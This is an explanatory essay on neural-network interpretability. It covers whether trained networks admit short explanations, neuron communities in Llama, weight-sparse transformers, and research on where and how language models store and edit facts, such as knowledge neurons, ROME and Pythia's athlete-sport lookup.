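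Lillicrap and Kording start their argument with games. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found anything comparable for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good Go have a heavy tail, meaning that however many you have learned, the remaining ones would still improve your play a lot. They put the number of reasonably likely games at about $10^{1600}$. Singling out one game takes about 5,300 bits, and advice that rules out half the games provides only one of those bits.

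The number of games can't support the argument alone. There are $10^{20}$ ways to add two numbers of up to ten digits, and one method taught in school covers them all. The argument depends on how quickly the rules become less important. Suppose a skill consists of a million rules. In one version, each rule adds half as much to performance as the rule before it. In the other, the tenth rule adds a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth adds a hundredth as much, and so on.

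| Share of full performance wanted | Rules needed if each adds half as much as the last | Rules needed with the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 750 |
| 90% | 4 | 237,000 |
| 99% | 7 | 866,000 |

Lillicrap and Kording expect knowledge of the world to look like the last column. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others. People recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each, so a network that performs as well as a person has to contain a similar amount of detail. The training code can be short because it specifies only how to absorb this detail from data.

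They also cite attempts to compress image classifiers. As of 2019, researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and nobody could interpret the compressed networks either. At 16 bits each, 100,000 parameters take 1.6 million bits, while a hundred lines of training code, at 80 characters a line, take at most 56,000 bits.

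They doubt the comparison with a gas because brain cells are not interchangeable, and because a brain cell can carry the effects of experiences going back to birth, while a gas atom soon loses all trace of its past. A trained network's weights also record its history. They also argue that a brief model of a brain could not do what the brain does, because the tasks depend on details that the model omits.

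This last step assumes that the description must be a working model, accurate enough that someone who had only the description could play Go or recognise a balloon. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rougher model of, say, eye movements might predict them well enough for some practical purposes. In the invented example, someone satisfied with a rougher model would accept the 20% row and need ten rules. Their argument therefore counts strongly against a short explanation that could replace the network, and much less against one that predicts some of its behaviour.

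The argument from balloons also assumes that the explanation has to contain the world's details. In the plurals example, the sender and receiver both had the list of singulars, so the explanation could leave it out. Likewise, a reader who owns an encyclopedia might need only the sentence "the model's information about balloons matches the encyclopedia's", plus a list of exceptions. We would have to test the model to find out whether that list is short, because the argument doesn't settle it.

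Lillicrap and Kording call their view a conjecture. They say it would be refuted if someone found an intermediate language for describing trained networks that was good enough for programmers to write a powerful network directly, without training it. Researchers can already write networks this way for tiny tasks, as with the compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters are "x".

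### Groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts

Most circuit studies start with a task that a researcher chose, so they can't show how much of a model's ordinary behaviour can be explained simply. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, started with text instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and looked for "neuron communities", groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly worked together.

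For each prompt, they took the model's most likely next token $\hat{y}$ and estimated how much each neuron affected its probability:

$$a_j = \left| h_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at the last token of the prompt. A neuron scores highly only if it is strongly active and the prediction is sensitive to it. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. The computation in the last two layers seemed to be spread over more neurons.

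They then built a graph that links two neurons if both make the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 1,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would coincide on about 0.1 prompts, so even five coincidences suggest a connection. Two neurons that each make the top five on a million prompts would coincide about 100,000 times by chance, so that many coincidences would not suggest a connection. They used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into densely linked groups, at six settings from coarse to fine, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which make the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

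Neurons that appear together may still do nothing important together, so each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the intervention lowered its probability to about 82%, and 0.7 means that it lowered it to about 50%. For a chosen set of layers, the tests are:

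- **Necessity.** Setting the community's neurons to zero must change the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" ones, must change it by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" ones, must change it by at least 0.7.

The last test is needed because some layers hardly affect some predictions, and for those predictions any group of neurons in the layer would pass the sufficiency test.

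One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the top word is "crucial", which would need "a" instead of "an".

The researchers tested this community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the community passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Keeping only the "always on" neurons gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Presumably some of the other neurons push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six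 normally outweigh them.

None of the six neurons is essential. Shilov and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts by keeping different subsets of the six and removing the other ordinary neurons in those layers. The strongest neuron alone produced most of the effect, but any five, even without the strongest, did about as well as all six. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

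### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of nearly nine million held-out prompts. A single community passed for at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and for at least twelve on 3.3%.

"Explained" here means only that a few neurons can stand in for the rest of one layer on one prompt. When a community passes this test in one layer, the other 31 layers and all the attention heads still run normally. The interventions apply only at the last token, so they don't change what the model computed at earlier tokens. The test doesn't show how the neurons produce their effect, and the "always on" neurons remain unexplained.

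Some of the coverage may also depend little on which neurons are grouped together. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.94% of the test prompts. Groups made by randomly swapping neurons among the communities within each layer still covered 2.91%. A shuffled group can presumably pass because it contains one or two neurons that matter on their own.

On the other hand, 10.3% isn't an upper limit. The method misses mechanisms that span several tokens, and at each setting it assigns a neuron to only one community. It also finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. But ten times as much text raised coverage very little over the smaller run, and finer or coarser settings added almost nothing, so getting much further probably requires a different method. (The two runs used different test prompts, so the comparison is rough.)

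A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by what they seem to do. Its labels may be too broad in places.

| Type | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Completing "each other" |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Holding down the word "fraction" |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Closing a parenthesis |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Promoting football vocabulary |
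| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finishing a word split into tokens |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Addition |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Vowel after "an" |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | |

This looks much like the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording described. At the setting that produced these communities, the best ten cover about 1.5% of all prompts, and all 5,281 together cover only 5.7%. A few grammatical groups are useful constantly, but a great many handle one phrase each. Describing every group in 30 words would take about 158,000 words, or more than ten hours of reading, and would only partly explain fewer than 6% of the predictions.

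Most of what the communities do is also fairly superficial. People want explanations of language models mainly to understand what the models know and how they reason, but retrieval and computation make up less than 3% of the covered prompts. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may concentrate frequent tasks with exact answers in a few neurons to protect those tasks from interference. If that is right, vaguer and rarer behaviours may be the least likely to have their own small groups of neurons.

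The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas question with the transcoder-based attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among the successes. This rate isn't directly comparable with that of the communities, though it is more than twice as high, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, while the communities were evaluated with fixed tests on ordinary text. Even a satisfying graph may capture only part of the computation.

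Some failures may be fixable, including those caused by freezing the attention patterns. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that adds sparse attention features to the graph and shows which earlier features made each one attend to a given token. The extension is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

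### Training models that are easier to describe

Researchers could train networks that are easier to describe than those ordinary training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which in the sparsest models left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, instead of the thousands it would have in an ordinary network, and this strongly discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

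The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure how simple the models were, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

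The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is removed, but not when the circuit itself is removed.

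A circuit for counting brackets provides better evidence of understanding, because researchers used it to predict mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes with two if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give 0.10 among 20 tokens and 0.02 among 100. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The rule "it closes brackets correctly" describes the model well on ordinary lists but doesn't predict this error.

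Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they picked because the circuits looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. The components of these circuits also have other functions. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the size of the model stays the same, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most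 capable models.

Sparsity also does not make the whole model short to describe. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, stating the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, and stating its value takes perhaps 16 more. Ten million nonzero weights would take around 270 million bits, more than the 160 million for a dense network with ten million weights. Sparsity does shorten the explanation of each behaviour, because a reader can ignore more of the network at a time.

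Other researchers have tried to explain the surviving weights one by one. According to Lin and colleagues, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim's standard for a public catalogue called Weightpedia is that someone should be able to write a short program that predicts when a given weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging for individual weights, but explaining a whole model with ten million nonzero weights this way would require one short program for each.

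A different approach keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token can affect the output. The sparse model's neurons scored 87% on a test in which a language model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron fired on new examples. Neurons from a dense model with similar prediction loss scored 61%, and random guessing would score 50%. However, the sparse model's MLP layers have eight times as many neurons as the dense model's.

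Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps about 95% of that probability on its own, and removing those neurons from the full model leaves about 20% of it. Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. Some of these circuits leave out much of what produces the prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of its probability, so the model evidently had other ways of predicting the word.

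Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. The dense layer imitated it well, but each of its neurons combined the work of about 150 of the original neurons. One mixed four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time. A smaller network can therefore be harder to explain than a larger one that does nearly the same thing.

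These results all come from a tiny model of very simple text. Korznikov and colleagues note that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model of this size, and Lillicrap and Kording expect the longest tail in these areas.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, with its terabytes of weights, to a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so big. They also argue that compression discards unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They would rather treat AI models like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules.

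A whole language model is unlikely to have a short explanation, because language models are valuable mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to write down. Modular addition has a formula of about 760 bits, which is why nobody needs a neural network to do it. But an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph to be useful. Engineers maintain software and aircraft with documentation that no one person has read in full, and a long explanation of a model could be used the same way if readers could find the part they needed.

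The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, since any explanation shorter than the model has to leave something out. The bracket circuit suggests that what is left out matters. A description of its mechanism predicted a failure on unusually long lists that a description of typical behaviour would have missed. The same objection applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend and that Hendrycks has worked on himself. In this method, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. A single pattern for honesty is a very compressed account, so it could also fail on unusual inputs.

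Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. The parts they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. In March 2025, the company gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". The addition neurons, the "an" community and the bracket circuit all came later, and together they make that verdict too harsh, but none of them comes close to explaining a whole language model.

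Supporters of full reverse engineering mostly accept that it is a long way off. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They reply that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison fits their own approach better. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls complete reverse engineering "a very ambitious bet". The argument for it is that an account built up from the smallest parts needs fewer assumptions. Reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is more useful today, but OpenAI warns that this may stop working.

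Gao and colleagues, who did the work OpenAI announced, also concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Gao presented the work in the Alignment Forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In response, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

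Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only part of what a language model does. They would train a sparse model to match an existing dense one on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those that involve deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They have tried an early, small-scale version, using trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

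This would take much less work than explaining everything, and it fits the practical standard of helping people predict or change what a model does. But someone has to choose the examples, and a sparse model trained on known cases of deception might describe those cases accurately and still miss a form of deception that nobody thought to include.

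## Accounting for stored facts

Facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played probably make up much of the long tail that Lillicrap and Kording expect in any network that knows about the world. An account of one such fact could cover where the model stores it, meaning which weights the model needs to recall it, and how those weights turn the name into the sport. An account of a whole model would have to list the facts it has stored. Researchers have mostly studied where facts are stored, partly because knowing a fact's location might make it possible to change the fact.

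### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory in which each neuron is one entry. The neuron's input weights $k_i$ are the entry's key, and the output weights $v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream are the entry's value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads.) Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

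$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function. This only rewrites the usual formula one neuron at a time, so it holds for every MLP layer, including one with random weights. What needs evidence is that the keys match recognisable patterns and that the values favour sensible continuations.

Geva and colleagues tested both on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They chose 160 neurons at random, and for each one a graduate student read the 25 training passages that activated it most. Every neuron had at least one pattern that recurred in three or more passages, and the average neuron had 3.6. Passages for neurons in the lower layers often ended with the same word, while those for neurons in the upper layers more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

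The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into scores for the words in the vocabulary and checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the neuron's top passage. One neuron's value favours "each", and 68% of its top 50 passages continue with that word, including "But when bees and wasps resemble". But the two words matched for almost no neurons in the first ten layers and for at most about 3.5% in the later ones, though even that is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance.

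A typical passage activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. So the layer's answer usually comes from adding up the contributions of hundreds of neurons, rather than from a single entry as in a dictionary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a possible "knowledge retrieval module".

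### Knowledge neurons

If each neuron is a memory entry, a fact might depend on only a few of them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for these neurons in BERT, using sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and measuring the probability $P$ of the right answer:

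$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from basic calculus. It means the exact score is how much the probability would drop if the neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated this score in 20 steps.

For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons that recurred across most wordings of the same fact, since some of the others might respond to the wording and have nothing to do with Dublin. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and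 doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

The small number of neurons per fact is partly a result of the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of wordings until the average number of neurons for each relation was between two and five. After a 29% drop, a probability of 0.60 for "Dublin" would still be about 0.43, so much of what supports the answer must be outside those neurons.

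Even a perfect set of knowledge neurons would not make a short explanation, because a list of where the facts are stored would be much longer than the facts themselves. Identifying four neurons out of 36,864 takes about 56 bits, while stating which of three equally common sports an athlete plays takes 1.58 bits.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", of which only one is correct. In BERT, the same neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those", and another for most pairs with "this" or "that". Grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same upper layers, which suggests that this concentration isn't specific to factual knowledge.

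When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, the model also gave a lower probability to "scattered", a word that usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to. The neuron therefore seems to track which words often occur together. Suppressing these grammar neurons reversed the model's choice at most 5.2% of the time. Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons replaced a fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

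### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They ran the model normally and saved its activations. They then ran it with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made it lose the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

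$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at one place, the last token of the subject's name after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLP tests restored several neighbouring layers at a time, so they point to a region of the model rather than a single layer.

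Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads later copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

They tested this by rewriting a fact in a single layer, a method they call ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. A key here is the full list of the layer's neuron activations, so a single fact can involve many neurons. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took its key $k_*$ from the average activations at the end of its name, following various random openings. They then searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" while still describing the Space Needle as the same kind of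 thing. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which measures how much the two keys overlap. In the simplest case, with $C$ equal to the identity matrix and $k_*$ of length 1, a key with an overlap of 0.05 moves by 5% as much as the Space Needle's key does. The matrix $C$ reduces these side effects for keys like those in ordinary text.

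On a standard set of questions, 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer. That supports the method as a way to edit facts, but it is weak evidence for the theory of how facts are stored, because ordinary training of a single layer on the new answer succeeded 99.6% of the time.

### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

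At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, far from the layers where edits usually succeed.

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

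Editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose five layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes a sixth layer add 15 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, although the first five still add 10 for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues think something like this happens, and that many layers could store a fact even though only some do. They still regard tracing as useful evidence about where information appears in the activations, such as at the last token of the subject's name. But the best place to edit need not be where the information is, so a successful edit cannot confirm a claim about where a fact is stored.

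Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits often change how a model responds to a particular wording more than they change the underlying fact. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also cite Yao and others, who tested whether models applied the consequences of an edit. If an edit moves someone's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should now say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Edits passed about 90% of tests with reworded questions but only about 50% of tests of their consequences.

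Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one defines "knowledge", but their examples also bear on how long an explanation has to be. If a model stores "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", a list of its associations needs two entries where an atlas needs one. The edits don't prove that the model stores them separately, since an edit might override the old fact in one kind of sentence and leave it unchanged for others.

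### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Knowing that the middle layers recall a fact doesn't explain how they do it. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

The mechanism is fairly simple in outline. For a two-token name, the first two attention layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the pair into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team could ablate most other parts of the early layers with little harm. They suggest treating the output of these MLP layers as an embedding for the whole name, much like the vector a model starts with for a single token,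 but with directions for all the facts the model has stored about the person.

They then tried to explain the roughly 50,000 neurons inside those five layers. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and write the sport directly. To test this, they compared each neuron's response to the full name with its responses to names that share only one part, such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". The neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving combined information from earlier neurons, so the lookup takes more than one step.

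Another hypothesis was that the early layers hash each name, scrambling it into a code almost nothing like the codes for similar names, and that later layers look up the sport for each code. If the early layers did nothing but hash, a classifier trained to read the sport from some athletes' codes should do no better than chance on other athletes. But its accuracy on them improved steadily through those layers. The strict version is therefore false, and the team could neither confirm nor rule out a looser one.

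The researchers stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They had also trained small networks to assign random labels to pairs of integers, which let them control all the data, but found these networks no easier to interpret.

An explanation could exist even though they didn't find one. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, far more than a model needs to store the sports of 1,500 athletes, and they also store many other facts. With so few answers to check, many accounts of what the neurons do could fit equally well, and some structure might become visible only when researchers study more of the facts together.

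### The argument that there is nothing in between to explain

The Google DeepMind team then asked whether they should have expected to succeed. Their argument relies on a distinction between features of one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan") and features that many examples share ("first name is George").

1. In a task of pure memorisation, knowing some answers doesn't help with the others, except by showing how common each answer is.
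2. No shared feature available before the lookup can therefore help to find the answer. If a first name predicted the sport, the task would not be pure memorisation. ("Plays basketball" is a shared feature, but it is the answer itself.)
3. Anything the network computes on the way must be either a shared feature that doesn't affect the answer or some mixture of features of individual athletes.
4. Those mixtures have no simpler meaning. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is just a table with a number for each athlete.
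5. The network adds up many such tables, and training has arranged for the total to favour the right sport. Without meaningful intermediate results, nobody can draw a circuit diagram of the usual kind, and the only complete account is the table of names and sports.

Any neuron is a table in this sense if the set of inputs is finite. But in a network that generalises, some of these tables also have a shorter description. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might have high values for exactly the images with a vertical edge on the left. The description "detects a vertical edge on the left" is then much more useful than the list of images.

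A counting argument supports the claim that the contents have no short description. If the three sports are equally common, the table for 1,500 athletes takes about 2,377 bits. There are about $2^{2{,}377}$ possible tables but fewer than $2^{2{,}357}$ descriptions shorter than 2,357 bits, so at most about one table in a million can have a description that saves more than 20 bits. If the sports aren't equally common, the table takes slightly fewer bits, about 2,230 for shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

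The fourth step is more questionable because it assumes that an intermediate result can be meaningful only as a property of the athletes. In a network that used hashing, the codes would not represent anything general about athletes, but a researcher could still explain their purpose and how the network computed them. The team accepts that a lookup might have structure of this kind. For example, each neuron's output might be a poor estimate, but with errors unrelated to those of the other neurons, so that the total is usually right. Their difficulty was practical, because whenever they ruled out one idea, many similar ones remained, and these were often harder to test.

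### How much a rule of thumb helps

Google DeepMind calls tasks that combine rules with memory, such as forming English plurals, "memorisation with rules of thumb". If a model uses the cultural origin of a name to predict an athlete's sport, an interpretable feature for that origin could appear between the name and the answer. The argument above would then apply only to what the rule doesn't explain.

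The rule can leave a lot unexplained. Suppose a rule guesses which of three sports each athlete plays, and when the guess is wrong, the other two sports are equally likely.

| How often the guess is right | Bits per athlete | Bits for 1,500 athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (no rule) | 1.58 | 2,377 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2,250 |
| 70% | 1.18 | 1,770 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 850 |

A rule that is right half the time shrinks the table to be memorised by only about 5%, and one that is right 70% of the time shrinks it by about a quarter. Neither figure counts the bits needed to state the rule.

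Some facts can also be predicted from others. Someone who has memorised that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't need to memorise his sport. If there are 90 equally common teams, storing an athlete's team takes about 6.5 bits and the sport adds nothing, while storing the two separately would take about 8.1 bits. Studying one attribute at a time, as the researchers did, could miss this kind of saving. The saving would shorten the list of facts, but each athlete's team would still have to be memorised.

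### A long list can have a short storage scheme

A telephone directory can be long even though "names in alphabetical order, each followed by a number" explains how it works. Something similar could be true of a network's weights, and there are mathematical constructions in which it is. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes one by Bietti and colleagues, which stores how likely each token $u$ is to follow each token $v$:

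$$W = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

Here $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability to be stored, and $w_E(v)$ and $w_U(u)$ are the vectors for the input and output tokens. If the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W$ by the vector for one token almost cancels the terms for all the others, leaving only that token's probabilities. The formula fits on one line, but with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it needs about 2.5 billion probabilities, and it does not reduce that number.

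Other researchers have studied how much a network can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on invented biographies and found that, after long training, the models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the athletes' sports would take up only about 1,200 of the roughly 260 million parameters in the five MLP layers in Pythia. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters. These results don't explain how a trained network stores facts.

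A challenge from 2026 asks people to show that they understand how networks store facts by building one that does. The facts are random combinations of two input tokens and a label, so a network can only memorise them. Entrants must set the weights of a small network without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, then measure how many facts it can store. The researchers who set the challenge had first switched parts of a one-layer transformer on and off. Adding an MLP layer let the model learn between 60% and 373% more facts, while replacing attention with a plain sum of two token vectors did not reduce the number learned, so they simplified the challenge network to little more than a row of ReLU neurons.

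Their own method assigns each label a set of neurons that are all silent whenever that label is right. Suppose the facts for one neuron's labels are the pairs A–X, A–Y and B–Z. In a simplified version of the method, the neuron has a weight of −1 for A, 0 for B and Z, and +1 for every other token. The weights for each of these three pairs add up to 0, so the ReLU outputs 0. The weights for an unrelated pair such as C–W add up to 2, so the neuron fires.

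Each neuron lowers the scores of its own labels when it fires. The right label always scores 0 because all its neurons are silent, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons fires. The network can make a mistake only when all of a wrong label's neurons happen to be silent. A neuron can be silent by coincidence, as the one in the example is for A–W, whatever that pair's label.

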